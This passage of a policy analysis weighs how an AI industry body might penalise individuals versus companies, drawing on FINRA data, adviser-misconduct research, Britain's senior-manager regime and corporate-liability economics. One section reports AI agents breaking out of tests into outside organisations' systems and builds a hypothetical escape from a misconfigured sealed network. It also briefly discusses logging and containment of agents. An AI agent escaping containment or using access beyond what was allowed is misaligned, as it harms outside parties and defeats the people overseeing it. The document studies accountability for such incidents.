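The table gives FINRA's heaviest penalties. The 2025 figures come from FINRA's annual report and the earlier ones from its *Key Statistics*, which may count cases slightly differently.

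| Penalty | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In 2025 FINRA barred or suspended 422 people, about one in every 1,500 it oversees. It expelled or suspended only five firms; most firms that break a rule pay a fine and keep operating.

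The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, across all types of penalty, down from 552 the year before. But fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Another law firm, CSG Law, counted 103 formal actions against small firms, an increase of 27%, while those against large firms fell by more than 30%. FINRA agreed that there had been an increase since 2020 but disputed CSG Law's figure for it (InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire as actions against firms* (2026)). Small firms have long complained that FINRA targets them because they cannot afford to fight back. An AI body with a few giant members and several small ones should expect the same complaint.

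### The 2026 review of FINRA's enforcement

In June 2026 FINRA (2026) published a review of its enforcement programme by Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner. They made 24 recommendations, mostly aimed at treating the accused more fairly and finishing cases sooner. Among other things, they wanted FINRA to:

- publish an enforcement manual;
- explain which violations it suspects when it refers a case to its enforcement staff;
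- let the accused read all the testimony, and normally allow at least 30 days for a reply, before bringing charges;
- set time limits for bringing cases, perhaps five years for breaches that have no specific tie to federal securities law;
- let a neutral person hear objections to unreasonable demands for information under Rule 8210;
- reward useful cooperation even when it is not "extraordinary".

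They also wanted FINRA to bring fewer "tag along" charges. When a broker breaks a technical rule, FINRA may add a charge under Rule 2010, which requires "high standards of commercial honor". An honest mistake then looks like dishonesty. An AI body could cause the same problem by charging people under a vague duty to "act responsibly", and the charge would probably hurt a named engineer's reputation for longer than a large company's.

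Eckert and Paredes wrote mainly about firms but said that individuals should generally get the same safeguards. They based their recommendations on dozens of meetings and their own judgement rather than an analysis of FINRA's cases, and they took no position on whether FINRA should bring more or fewer cases. FINRA has promised the manual and is considering how to respond to the other recommendations.

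### Financial advisers who lose one job and find another

The best evidence on whether offenders stay in the industry comes from BrokerCheck. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) summarises the two economists' research with Mark Egan on about 1.2 million financial advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. They measured misconduct using the customer complaints, disciplinary events and financial matters that advisers have to disclose. Common allegations included misrepresentation, unauthorised trading and fraud. The median settlement was $40,000, but a few very large ones raised the average to $550,000. Some advisers whose cases were settled may have been innocent, since a firm can settle a complaint just to end it.

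*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) reported that 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and that the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as comparable colleagues in the same firm and place at the same time.

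Firms did punish misconduct. In the following year, 48% of financial advisers with misconduct left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But the slides for *Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, by Egan, Matvos and Seru, show that 44% of those who left joined another firm within a year. Including those who stayed at their firm, almost three-quarters of the advisers with misconduct still worked in the industry a year later. Among advisers who left without recent misconduct, only slightly more, 52%, joined another firm within a year. The comparison is rough, because people leave jobs for many reasons, but the penalty for a bad record looks small.

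The new employers tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff and to punish it less. Matvos and Seru call this "matching on misconduct". They think these firms survive partly because many customers don't know misconduct records exist or cannot interpret them. Misconduct was 19% more common in counties with below-average incomes and education.

Firms also punished men and women unequally. After misconduct, 55% of women lost their jobs, compared with 46% of men, although the women's misconduct was if anything less costly. Only a third of the women who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry, compared with half of the men. The economists found a gap in job losses of 32 percentage points at firms with no women executives, and no gap at firms where men and women were equally represented among executives. If an AI body leaves discipline to each employer, it should at least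 collect figures on who gets punished and for what.

### What this means for AI companies

AI companies have even more reason to overlook an engineer's record. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and few people have trained a frontier model. If a company fires one of them, a competitor may hire her. Discipline therefore has the same free-riding problem as testing. Every company might prefer that careless people across the industry lose their jobs, but each gains by keeping its own careless staff or hiring another company's.

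Motives for misconduct also differ between finance and AI. A financial adviser who cheats a client usually does it for her own gain and exposes her firm to a lawsuit, whereas an engineer who skips a safety test may be helping her employer launch sooner. Her employer may therefore have less reason to fire her, which suggests that discipline by employers alone would be weaker in AI than in finance.

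A fine might not have much effect on an employee who earns $1 million a year. A $50,000 fine is about 18 days of her pay, and the company could quietly refund it unless the body's rules forbade that. An unpaid suspension of three months would cost her $250,000 and keep her away from the work she enjoys. A ban on employing her would cost her far more, but only the body's members would have to obey it, so she could join a company outside the body or raise money to start one.

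AI also has no BrokerCheck, so a new employer might not know what she had done. But researchers at the leading companies often know one another, so the employer may hear about it anyway. A public register would help employers that want to avoid careless staff. The financial evidence suggests it would do little to stop other employers from hiring them, and a hospital buying an AI model is unlikely to look up who tested it.

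### Professional societies

Computing already has professional societies with codes of ethics. The best known are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Both have committees that consider ethics complaints against members and give the accused a chance to respond. In a serious case, a society can reprimand or suspend a member, and its heaviest penalty is generally expulsion.

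A member expelled by the ACM could still work at a frontier developer, because the job does not require membership. The ACM can also refuse to publish papers by people who commit plagiarism or other research misconduct. That could badly hurt an academic, but it would not stop them from publishing at several of the main AI conferences, including NeurIPS, which other organisations run.

The societies' codes are also too general for many AI cases. A duty to avoid harm gives little guidance on whether a six-week trial of an untested model broke the rules. The codes would be more useful in cases of clear dishonesty, such as inventing test results. An AI body could make expulsion from a society a stronger penalty by requiring certain staff to be members, but it would then depend on a society with thousands of other members and no special knowledge of frontier models.

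Some legal and actuarial work is reserved for qualified people, so those who lose their qualification can no longer do it. A disbarred American lawyer cannot represent clients in court. American insurers need a qualified actuary's opinion every year on whether they have set aside enough money for claims, and an actuary who lost that qualification could no longer sign one.

### A licence for safety officers

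Thomas proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Each developer would designate safety officers, and those who sign off on required evaluations could need a licence from the industry body. Officers from all the companies would also form a standing committee, modelled on a technical committee at NERC, that could warn the body's board directly about new risks.

He says the licence would give officers "personal accountability and a portable credential". Suppose an executive presses an officer to certify a test that the company never finished. The officer can answer that if she signed, she would lose her licence and could no longer do the same job anywhere in the industry. If the company fires her for refusing, she can use the licence to work for a competitor. This protection makes licensing more attractive than a simple list of punishments.

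Under the British drug industry's code, a doctor or pharmacist generally has to certify promotional material before a company uses it. That person also answers to a professional regulator that can end their career, so they may refuse to sign even if the company orders them to.

Thomas's proposal leaves open what an officer would have to know, which offences she would lose her licence for, and whether the company would have to obey her if she refused to sign. If it did not have to, it could launch the model anyway or look for a more obliging officer. The body could require the company to report every refusal, so that a second officer would at least know that the first had refused.

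Hassabis proposes much less. Developers of frontier models would "be encouraged" to adopt good practices, including "vetting key personnel". He does not define vetting. It could mean checking for foreign spies, which would do nothing about a loyal employee who ignores safety rules. He models his plan on FINRA, but it includes no exams, licences or penalties for individuals.

### Which jobs to cover

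| Role | A clear breach | A harder case | A suitable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who signs an evaluation | Certifying a test that nobody ran | A test that missed a dangerous ability | Suspension or loss of licence |
| Head of security | Hiding a break-in from the body | A break-in despite reasonable precautions | Reprimand, or a bar from security roles |
| Person who decides on release | Launching a model before a required test | Launching on an ambiguous result | Suspension or a bar from release decisions |
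| Ordinary researcher | Altering test results | Following a manager's instruction to skip a step | Usually the employer's own discipline |

Penalties are easiest to apply to the signer, because a signature connects a named person to a specific claim. But she can be wrong in good faith if colleagues gave her incomplete results. She should therefore have a right to see the underlying records, and anyone who misled her should be held accountable.

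The industry body should be careful about punishing a head of security for a break-in, since skilled attackers sometimes defeat good defences. It would do better to punish concealment. In 2022 an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation by hiding a 2016 data breach. An AI industry body could require prompt disclosure of break-ins and penalise anyone who deliberately delayed it.

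The person who decides on a release has the most power to ignore a warning and often the strongest reason to. This may be the chief executive, who could also help choose the body's board. If a committee decides, each member can blame the others, so the company should name one responsible person beforehand. The case for holding senior managers liable is strongest where they could have stopped the breach.

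Licensing every researcher would be excessive. FINRA can give licensing exams to hundreds of thousands of people because brokers do fairly similar work, whereas AI researchers range from mathematicians to chip specialists. An exam for them would quickly go out of date and might shut out good people with unusual backgrounds. Researchers who fake results should still face a penalty, which the industry body could impose through their employers.

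A narrow licence would give the body few cases to decide. If six companies had five licensed signers each, the body would oversee 30 people. If it suspended or barred them at the rate FINRA did brokers in 2025, it would do so about once every 50 years. AI signers may behave very differently from brokers, but the body would still have too few past cases to show how it treats breaches, so it would need to publish detailed examples of breaches and penalties in advance.

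### Objections from employees

Staff could reasonably object that nobody has settled what good practice is. METR thought Anthropic had relied on a weak survey in its risk report, but punishing the staff who wrote it would turn a scientific disagreement into an offence. The body can avoid this by penalising only breaches that take little judgement to identify, such as certifying a test that never happened, deleting results or lying to investigators. Someone who carefully followed a poor method would go unpunished, which seems acceptable while methods are immature, and the body can correct the method by changing the common standard.

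A more serious worry is that people will stop speaking up. Non-punitive reporting would protect an engineer who admits an honest mistake, but a company could still retaliate against a critic by firing her and reporting her to the body for mishandling confidential information. Brokers face a similar risk because FINRA relies on firms' reports about departing employees. The body should investigate an employer's accusation independently, let the employee see and answer it, and publish nothing until it has reached a finding. If the employee had recently raised a safety concern, the body should also check whether the company was retaliating.

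Employment law would limit what a contract can do. California, where several frontier developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working in their profession. A clause in which an engineer agrees that the body may bar them from every member company might therefore be unenforceable there. California also restricts deductions from wages, so a company might not be able to collect the body's fine from an employee's pay. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, gives many employees a right to challenge an unfair dismissal. Reprimands, retraining and removal from a particular role would usually carry less legal risk. An industry-wide bar would be easier to defend in court if a statute authorised it, as American securities law authorises FINRA's bars.

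The last objection is that employers could use a shared list to control their workers. British construction companies did this for years through the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on more than 3,000 people. Some were listed because they had raised safety concerns. Technology companies have also colluded over staff. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit over agreements not to recruit one another's employees.

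An AI body would need rules that made its list hard to abuse. The list should include only breaches of written rules that have been proven to people who do not work for the member companies. The person concerned should be able to see the entry, challenge it and apply to have it removed after a fixed time. A ban should cover only the kind of work involved in the breach. The manager in the example might lose the right to approve access to new models for two years, but any member could still hire her as a programmer.

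## Choosing between the person and the company

Once the industry body has confirmed the six-week breach in the running example, it could penalise the manager, the company or both. Five points affect the choice.

| Point | Reason to penalise the person | Reason to penalise the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the breach | She knew the rule and could have followed it | Prevention needed staff, time or equipment that she did not control |
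| Who gained from it | She earned a bonus or covered up a mistake | The company launched sooner |
| Who can pay | She can lose a role or a licence | Only the company can pay for a large harm |
| What happens to reporting | She lied, so leniency would only protect liars | Her colleagues would hide honest mistakes if the body punished her for one |
| Whether the cause remains | She might do the same at her next employer | Her replacement would face the same deadline and the same bonus |

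The manager could have refused the engineers access, which is a reason to penalise her. But most of the gain went to the company. If an early start is worth $400 million to the company and $100,000 to her, no penalty on her can recover the $400 million. Her superiors may also have caused the problem, for example by setting a launch date that left no time for outside testing. Removing her would then change little, just as replacing the operators who slept on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant would have left in place the managers who tolerated it.

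Buell (2017) argues in *Criminally Bad Management* that the law often targets managers, even when they commit no crime themselves, because they have so much influence over employees, and that managers' collective decisions, sometimes called corporate culture, can cause corporate crime.

### When the company pays for the full harm

Economists usually begin with a simple arrangement in which only the company pays, and it pays for all the harm its staff cause, however careful it was. A breach that does $50 million of damage then costs the company $50 million, so it has reason to prevent the breach if it can do so for less. The company also knows its own staff, so it can decide whether training, closer supervision or dismissal would work best. The industry body needs to know only how much harm the breach did.

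*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites evidence that certain corporate crimes are more common where companies reward staff for short-run profits. An industry body would struggle to write a rule separating good bonuses from dangerous ones, but a company that expected to pay for any damage it caused might drop its launch-day bonuses without such a rule.

This works only if the company can discipline its staff severely enough. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example where it fails, in which an accident would do $500,000 of harm. An employee can reduce the chance of an accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, which costs her $2,000 in effort. Her care benefits society overall because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm.

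The most the company can do after an accident is withhold her wages of about $32,000. Taking care reduces her chance of losing them by three percentage points, which is worth only about $970 to her. Taking care costs her $2,000, so she doesn't do it, even though the company pays for every accident. The penalty would have to exceed about $67,000 to change her decision.

If the state can also fine her $100,000, an accident would cost her about $133,000 including her wages. Taking care is then worth about $4,000 to her, so she does it. She demands higher pay for the risk of a fine, but the company's expected costs still fall from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state subtracts her fine from what the company owes. Polinsky and Shavell recommend this subtraction because the company already bears the expected fine through her wages, and charging it for the full harm as well would make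 its product too expensive.

Separate penalties on employees therefore help when an outside authority can take away more than the employer can. Polinsky and Shavell had in mind the state, which can jail people who don't pay. An AI industry body can't jail anyone, and its fines might be no easier to collect than the employer's own claims against the employee. But it can affect whether other companies hire her. If an engineer earning $1 million a year can find an equivalent job within a month, dismissal costs her roughly $80,000. A two-year bar from her kind of work at every member company could cost her far more, where such a bar is enforceable.

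The example also assumes that the company wants her to take care. A voluntary AI body can rarely make a company pay for the full harm, because the company would leave first. The company may then be better off if she skips the test. An individual penalty would still give her a reason to refuse, but the company could offer her a bonus large enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Different standards for staff and companies

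Polinsky and Shavell would make the company pay whenever its activities cause harm, but penalise employees only for negligence, meaning taking less care than a set standard requires. An employee who meets the standard faces no penalty, so she has a strong reason to meet it. The company must pay even when everyone was careful, because otherwise its prices would leave out the harm that careful work sometimes causes.

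This division suits AI well, because some accidents will happen even when the people involved followed every rule. The company profits from the work and can pay for the damage.

Wrong verdicts weaken the case for penalising employees. If the body sometimes finds careful people negligent, staff may become too cautious or avoid useful work. For example, good engineers could refuse to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, even though those tests are among the most valuable for safety.

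### Why a company might stop looking for breaches

Making the company pay can discourage it from monitoring its staff, a side effect identified in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994). Monitoring deters some breaches, but it also creates evidence of the rest, which investigators can demand and use against the company. If that evidence adds more to the company's expected penalties than deterrence removes, the company saves money by not monitoring.

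The table uses the numbers of breaches and detection rates in Arlen and Kraakman's example. The dollar amounts are invented.

| Company's choice | Breaches | Share discovered | Fine per discovered breach | Expected fines | Monitoring cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 1/5 | $10 million | $10 million | 0 | $10 million |
| Monitoring, same fine | 3 | 1/2 | $10 million | $15 million | $1 million | $16 million |
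| Monitoring, reduced fine | 3 | 1/2 | $4 million | $6 million | $1 million | $7 million |

If the fine is the same whether or not the company monitors, monitoring prevents two breaches but costs the company an extra $6 million. Raising the fine makes the problem worse. At $100 million per breach, a company that monitored would expect to pay $50 million more in fines than one that didn't. A company that profits from the breaches has even less incentive to monitor.

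Monitoring does not always backfire like this. If it cut the number of breaches to two and only a third of breaches came to light, the company's expected fines would fall by a third. But the company might still monitor too little, because its savings would be smaller than the benefit to the public of three fewer breaches.

Arlen and Kraakman propose setting a high penalty and reducing it for companies that monitor their staff, investigate suspicions and report what they find. The reduced penalty should equal the harm from a breach divided by the chance of detection. If each breach does $2 million of harm and half are detected, the reduced penalty is $4 million, as in the last row. The company then expects to pay $6 million for three breaches that do $6 million of harm, and it saves $3 million by monitoring.

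A full pardon would be simpler, but the company would face no penalty for the remaining breaches, so it would have less reason to prevent them in ways the rules don't mention, such as changing its bonuses.

The reduction also makes the company's threats to its own staff more believable. Engineers may doubt that anyone reads the logs, or that their employer would report a valuable colleague. They have less reason to doubt either if the employer would lose a large reduction by ignoring violations.

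The body would have to judge whether the monitoring was real. Arlen and Kraakman note that courts can assess equipment, such as a tape recorder, more easily than human diligence. An industry body could check that a company records everything its AI agents do and blocks their access to the internet, but it would be much harder to tell whether the staff reviewing those records were paying attention.

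American law already has such arrangements. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states gave some legal protection to companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman thought both approaches gave companies too little incentive to monitor, investigate and report. Their proposal is based on theory rather than a trial, so an AI body that adopted it should check whether self-reports increased.

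Hamdani and Klement studied professional firms in light of the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and argue that penalties that threaten such a firm's survival can discourage monitoring inside it. An industry body for AI companies should therefore be wary of making expulsion the standard penalty for a serious breach that a company finds and reports itself.

### Junior staff who take the blame

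Discounts for cooperation create another risk, because a company that pays less when it hands over a culprit has a reason to find one. A junior engineer is a convenient choice. Her login is in the records because she started the test, but the director who told her to hurry may have done so in person, leaving no record.

Polinsky and Shavell mention the opposite problem, that a guilty employee may escape because nobody can tell who in a team was responsible. Both can happen in the same case. A body could reduce the risk with a few rules:

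- The company earns its discount by reporting quickly and preserving records, and gets nothing extra for naming someone.
- Investigators ask who set the deadline and who approved the work before they charge the person who carried it out.
- An employee who objected in writing to a superior's order, and did not hide the problem afterwards, faces no penalty for having obeyed it.
- The company may pay for her lawyer, but the lawyer acts only for her.

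The third rule needs an exception for obvious and extreme danger. A written objection should not excuse someone who knowingly helps release a model that could cause mass deaths.

Subtracting an employee's fine from the company's penalty would also reward the company for finding someone to blame. Arlen and Kraakman would not make the subtraction for deliberate wrongs, because a company doesn't normally pay staff more to make up for the risk of being punished for wrongs it doesn't want them to commit. An AI body could reasonably skip the subtraction in every case, because a $50,000 fine on an engineer is trivial compared with a penalty of hundreds of millions on her employer.

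### A named executive for each duty

Britain has tried to stop blame from falling on junior staff or getting lost in committees. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers were protected by an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", according to Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* (2022). The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in 2016, first for banks and later for most of the financial industry. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, enforce it.

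Each bank has to assign certain duties to named senior managers and record who is responsible for what. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can look up the executive responsible for that area. To find her guilty, they have to show that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

The regime also has a certification scheme for less senior staff who could do significant harm. Their employer must check every year that they are fit for the job. Conduct rules, such as a duty to act with integrity, cover most other employees too.

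The failure of a computer migration at the British bank TSB is unusually relevant to AI companies that hire outside testers. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data onto a new platform run mainly by an outside supplier. The platform failed immediately, affecting all of TSB's branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers. Service did not return to normal until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

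The PRA then fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. According to the Bank of England, he had assured TSB's board that the supplier was ready without making sure TSB had enough evidence from it. He was responsible for TSB's compliance with the rules on outsourcing, so the regulators did not have to work out which of many managers should have checked.

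The bank paid about 600 times as much as the executive. That seems sensible, since the bank could pay for a large failure and his fine was for a specific decision he made. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* identified the case as the first for a breach of the conduct rules written specifically for senior managers, seven years after the regime began.

### How often Britain penalises senior managers

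Such cases are rare. The consultancy Bovill found that the FCA had opened 64 investigations under the regime and taken action in only one, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. More than half were still open.

GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reported that the single case concerned Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. The two regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 because he had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. A penalty on a person can therefore protect reporting as well as discourage it. A fine on Barclays alone would have been a much weaker warning to other chief executives who wanted to identify an anonymous critic.

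Later FCA figures cover January 2022 to late 2024. Of the closed investigations into senior managers for which the FCA gave an outcome, two ended in a fine or public censure, 28 ended in no formal action, and none ended in a ban. The FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024.

By comparison, the FCA closed 44% of all its enforcement operations without further action in 2025/26, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement*. The periods and types of case differ, but senior managers seem to escape formal action more often than other targets.

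Low numbers could mean that executives have become careful or that "reasonable steps" is a hard standard to enforce against people with good lawyers and plenty of paperwork, and the figures don't show which. In terms of the earlier deterrence condition, an executive who looked only at the record of fines would think a penalty very unlikely. She might still fear an investigation, which can last for years and make it harder to find another job.

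### What the 2026 reforms change

The British government now considers parts of the regime too burdensome. According to its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms with many certified staff complained about having to do thousands of assessments a year, and several called the certificate a formality. A small minority thought the scheme encouraged responsibility below the top level and feared that standards would diverge, particularly among smaller firms.

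The government and regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. The government plans to remove the certification scheme, including the annual checks, from the statute and let the regulators decide what should replace it. It would also repeal the detailed statutory provisions on recording managers' responsibilities, though the regulators could keep such requirements in their own rules. These changes need legislation, but the regulators have already eased some of their own rules, and most of the changes in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) took effect on 24 April.

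Firms currently need the regulators' approval before appointing a senior manager. Under the plan, they could fill some senior posts by checking the candidate themselves and notifying the regulators. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) notes that managers appointed this way would still have to meet all the regime's requirements for senior managers.

An AI body could copy the named duties without the annual certificates. Each member might name one executive as responsible for testing before release, another for containing AI agents during tests and a third for reporting incidents. It would probably suit the body better to be notified of these appointments than to approve them, because with so few members, approval would mean competitors vetting one another's executives.

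A company could assign safety duties to someone without the authority to delay a launch, who would then take the blame for decisions made above her. The industry body should require companies to give this person the power to stop work and direct access to the board. If the chief executive overrules her, responsibility for that decision should pass to the chief executive.

### Employers who pay their employees' fines

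A fine on a manager does little if her employer refunds it. Polinsky and Shavell would still allow refunds as long as the company and the employee together pay for the full harm. A company that bears the whole cost has no reason to encourage carelessness, so it would refund a fine only when sparing the employee the risk was worth more than preserving the incentive to be careful.

That condition would rarely hold in a voluntary AI body, where a company pays no more than its membership is worth. The company could keep most of the profit from a breach and refund the manager's fine out of the rest. The body should therefore forbid such refunds, as some laws and regulations do. The FCA's rules bar firms from paying fines that it imposes on their staff, and the American statute on bribing foreign officials contains a similar ban.

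A company could evade the ban with a larger bonus or a well-timed promotion. To discourage this, the body could require the company to report any penalised employee's pay for the next two years. It could also use penalties that are harder for the company to offset, such as removing a manager's authority to approve tests, which the company cannot restore even if it keeps paying her.

### AI agents that broke out of their tests

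Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. Ministers accepted a review's recommendation to consider changing the criminal law for serious misconduct, according to Piper Alderman. It is undecided whether penalties under Australia's planned AI law would apply to directors and senior officers.

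The following case is hypothetical and is not an accusation against anyone at these companies or their contractors. Suppose a developer hires an outside contractor to provide a sealed network for a hacking test. The common standard requires that agents in such a test have no route to the internet. The contractor says the network is sealed, but one setting is wrong. One of the developer's engineers starts the test on a Friday evening, and over the weekend the agents find a way out and break into a retailer's servers, doing $20 million of damage.

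The body could fairly require the engineer to follow a written checklist. Before starting the test, she might have to confirm that she cannot reach an outside address from inside the network. She should also know how to stop the test, and she should report anything strange within a day. It would be unfair to expect her to foresee an escape route that nobody had thought of.

If she ran the check and the network appeared sealed, she should face no penalty, however much damage followed. If she forgot the check and said so promptly, retraining would be enough. If she saw the check fail and started the test anyway, she should be suspended from running tests, unless a superior ordered her to continue over her written objection.

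**The responsible executive** did not configure the network and probably could not have spotted the wrong setting, so the body should ask what she arranged beforehand. As with TSB's supplier, the contractor's word would not be enough, and she should have had someone test the seal independently. She should also have made sure somebody with the authority to switch the agents off was watching them over the weekend.

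The case against her would be much stronger if agents had nearly escaped from a similar test two months earlier and she had changed nothing. A reprimand might then be too mild, and the body could remove her from that role. If she had asked for weekend staff and the chief executive had refused to pay for them, the body should hold the chief executive responsible instead.

The company should compensate the retailer even if every employee was careful, because it chose to run the test and its agents did the damage. The industry body could also require it to suspend similar tests until an outsider has checked the networks. Halting all safety testing would be unwise, since it might leave dangerous abilities undiscovered.

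Any further penalty should depend on how the company monitored and reported. If its staff noticed the intrusion on Saturday, stopped the agents, and warned the retailer and the body on Sunday, the company should get the reduced penalty. If the retailer discovered the break-in two weeks later, and the company's unread logs had recorded it from the start, the company should get the full penalty. A company that kept no logs should get no reduction either, or members would have a reason not to keep them.

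An outside contractor may not belong to the body, so the body would need to regulate it through its members. Members could agree to hire only accredited contractors whose contracts let investigators see their records. The contractor should have to describe its network accurately, test the seal before each use, and report escapes to the body as well as to its client. If it reported only to its client, the client could persuade it to stay silent. Arlen and Kraakman see this weakness in outside monitors generally.

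If the contractor had claimed to test the seal and hadn't, it could lose its accreditation, and the developer could sue it for some or all of the $20 million. The two companies together should pay for the retailer's loss only once. If each had to pay the full amount, hacking tests would cost the industry more than the harm they cause, and companies might run fewer of them.

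## Who decides a case

If the developer in the running example still contests the finding after replying to the investigators, someone who took no part in the investigation has to decide the case. Most of the AI proposals are modeled on FINRA, where a contested case can go through six stages.

| Stage | Who decides | Possible conflict of interest | Does the penalty apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Enforcement staff, with approval from a separate staff office | Staff may want a quick result | Only if the firm agrees to it |
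| Hearing | One FINRA employee and two people from the industry | The employee works for the body that brought the case, and the other two may compete with the firm | Usually not, if the firm appeals |
| Appeal | A council of up to 15, mostly from outside the industry | Some members work for competitors | Usually not |
| Board review | FINRA's governors | Ten of the 22 come from the industry | Usually not |
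| Supervisor | The SEC | The president can remove its commissioners | A bar does, but other penalties generally wait |
| Court | Federal appeal judges | Little, though they may lack technical knowledge | Yes, unless the SEC or the court pauses it |

Before filing charges, FINRA's staff send the firm a Wells notice setting out the charges they intend to recommend. The firm then has 30 days to argue against them. According to Eckert and Paredes's review for FINRA, staff now also meet the firm when a case first reaches the enforcement department and update the firm at least every 90 days.

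Most cases against firms end in a settlement. A firm that fights may have to go through every internal appeal and then the SEC before it reaches an outside judge, which could discourage even a firm with a good defence from fighting. A settlement can also let a powerful member off lightly, so it matters who approves it. FINRA's by-laws give that job to the appeal council, the National Adjudicatory Council, but the council has for years left it to the separate staff office. Eckert and Paredes want FINRA to reconsider this. An AI body would have few cases, so it could easily ask outsiders to approve every settlement.

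If the two sides cannot settle, FINRA's chief hearing officer appoints the panel. The industry panelists are mostly current or former FINRA committee members, as FINRA's *Guide to the Disciplinary Hearing Process* explains. The panel issues a written decision, which the firm can generally take to the appeal council, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-45*.

Any governor can also call a case for the board to review. FINRA's chief executive is a governor, and he has mostly stayed out of pending cases, partly because he might later have to judge them. Eckert and Paredes think he should get involved anyway. An AI body could avoid this conflict by not letting its chief executive vote on appeals.

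Thomas's plan has fewer stages. A developer could appeal a formal ruling to the body's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. A voluntary body such as SAFA would have no supervisor, so its members would probably have to agree on an outside arbitrator.

### Whether the penalty waits for the appeal

FINRA's rules generally pause a penalty during an internal appeal or give the firm time to request a pause (FINRA, 2025). A firm that loses the appeal then has 30 days to apply to the SEC, which extends the deadline only in extraordinary circumstances (Federal Register, 2025).

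Under FINRA's *9370. Application to SEC for Review*, applying to the SEC automatically suspends a fine but not a bar, so a barred broker must stop work while she appeals unless the SEC suspends the bar. In 2025, after a court ruling, FINRA changed its rules so that expulsions generally take effect only after the SEC has finished its review. FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member* describes a case in which the SEC put a crowdfunding site's expulsion on hold and nobody objected.

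A fine on an AI company could wait for the appeal in the same way, because the company can pay it later with interest. It is harder to decide when a penalty that delays a model's release should start. Suppose the delay is 20 weeks and the model would earn $70 million a week. If the delay starts immediately and the developer wins its appeal, the developer may have lost up to $1.4 billion in sales that the body cannot repay. If the delay starts only after an appeal that takes a year, the developer can sell the model throughout that year, and the model may be nearly obsolete by the end of it.

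The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for reviewing such decisions and say whether a developer may release the model under interim safeguards. The developer might, for example, sell it with the hacking abilities blocked. If the developer lost the appeal, the body could apply the 20 weeks to that developer's next model. This would work if the developer had skipped a test on a model that later proved safe. But a model that might help someone build a biological weapon should stay off the market during the appeal, and the judges should decide within days rather than months.

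### Judges who work for rivals

FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, so it can usually find panelists with no particular interest in the accused firm. FINRA's *9231. Appointment by the Chief Hearing Officer of Hearing Panel* requires each industry panelist to work for a member firm or have retired from one.

SAFA has three planned members. If it copied this rule and someone accused Anthropic, the panelists would have to come from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic itself. Google and OpenAI compete with Anthropic for customers, so both would gain from a penalty against it, but Google would also lose as an investor in Anthropic.

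Panelists from rival companies could be biased for or against the company they judge. A panelist from OpenAI might welcome a long delay for Anthropic, or might be lenient because Anthropic's staff would judge OpenAI next time. Retired staff would often still own shares in their old company.

An AI body should therefore drop FINRA's rule and choose panelists from outside the industry, such as retired judges, accident investigators and academic computer scientists. Engineers from member companies could give evidence but not vote. Panels would lose some expertise, and someone who has never trained a model may find it hard to recognise a poor excuse. An academic with that expertise may have taken research money from one of the companies.

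### Secret evidence

The evidence in a brokerage case is mostly emails, trades and client records. In an AI case, it could include a developer's training methods, the abilities of an unreleased model or a working way around its safeguards. A panel member who works for a rival could pass the training methods to their employer, and a criminal who obtained the other information could use it.

An article from the Council on Foreign Relations points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. An AI body would soon hold such information about every member, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Some panelists might need security clearances, which would shrink an already small pool of judges.

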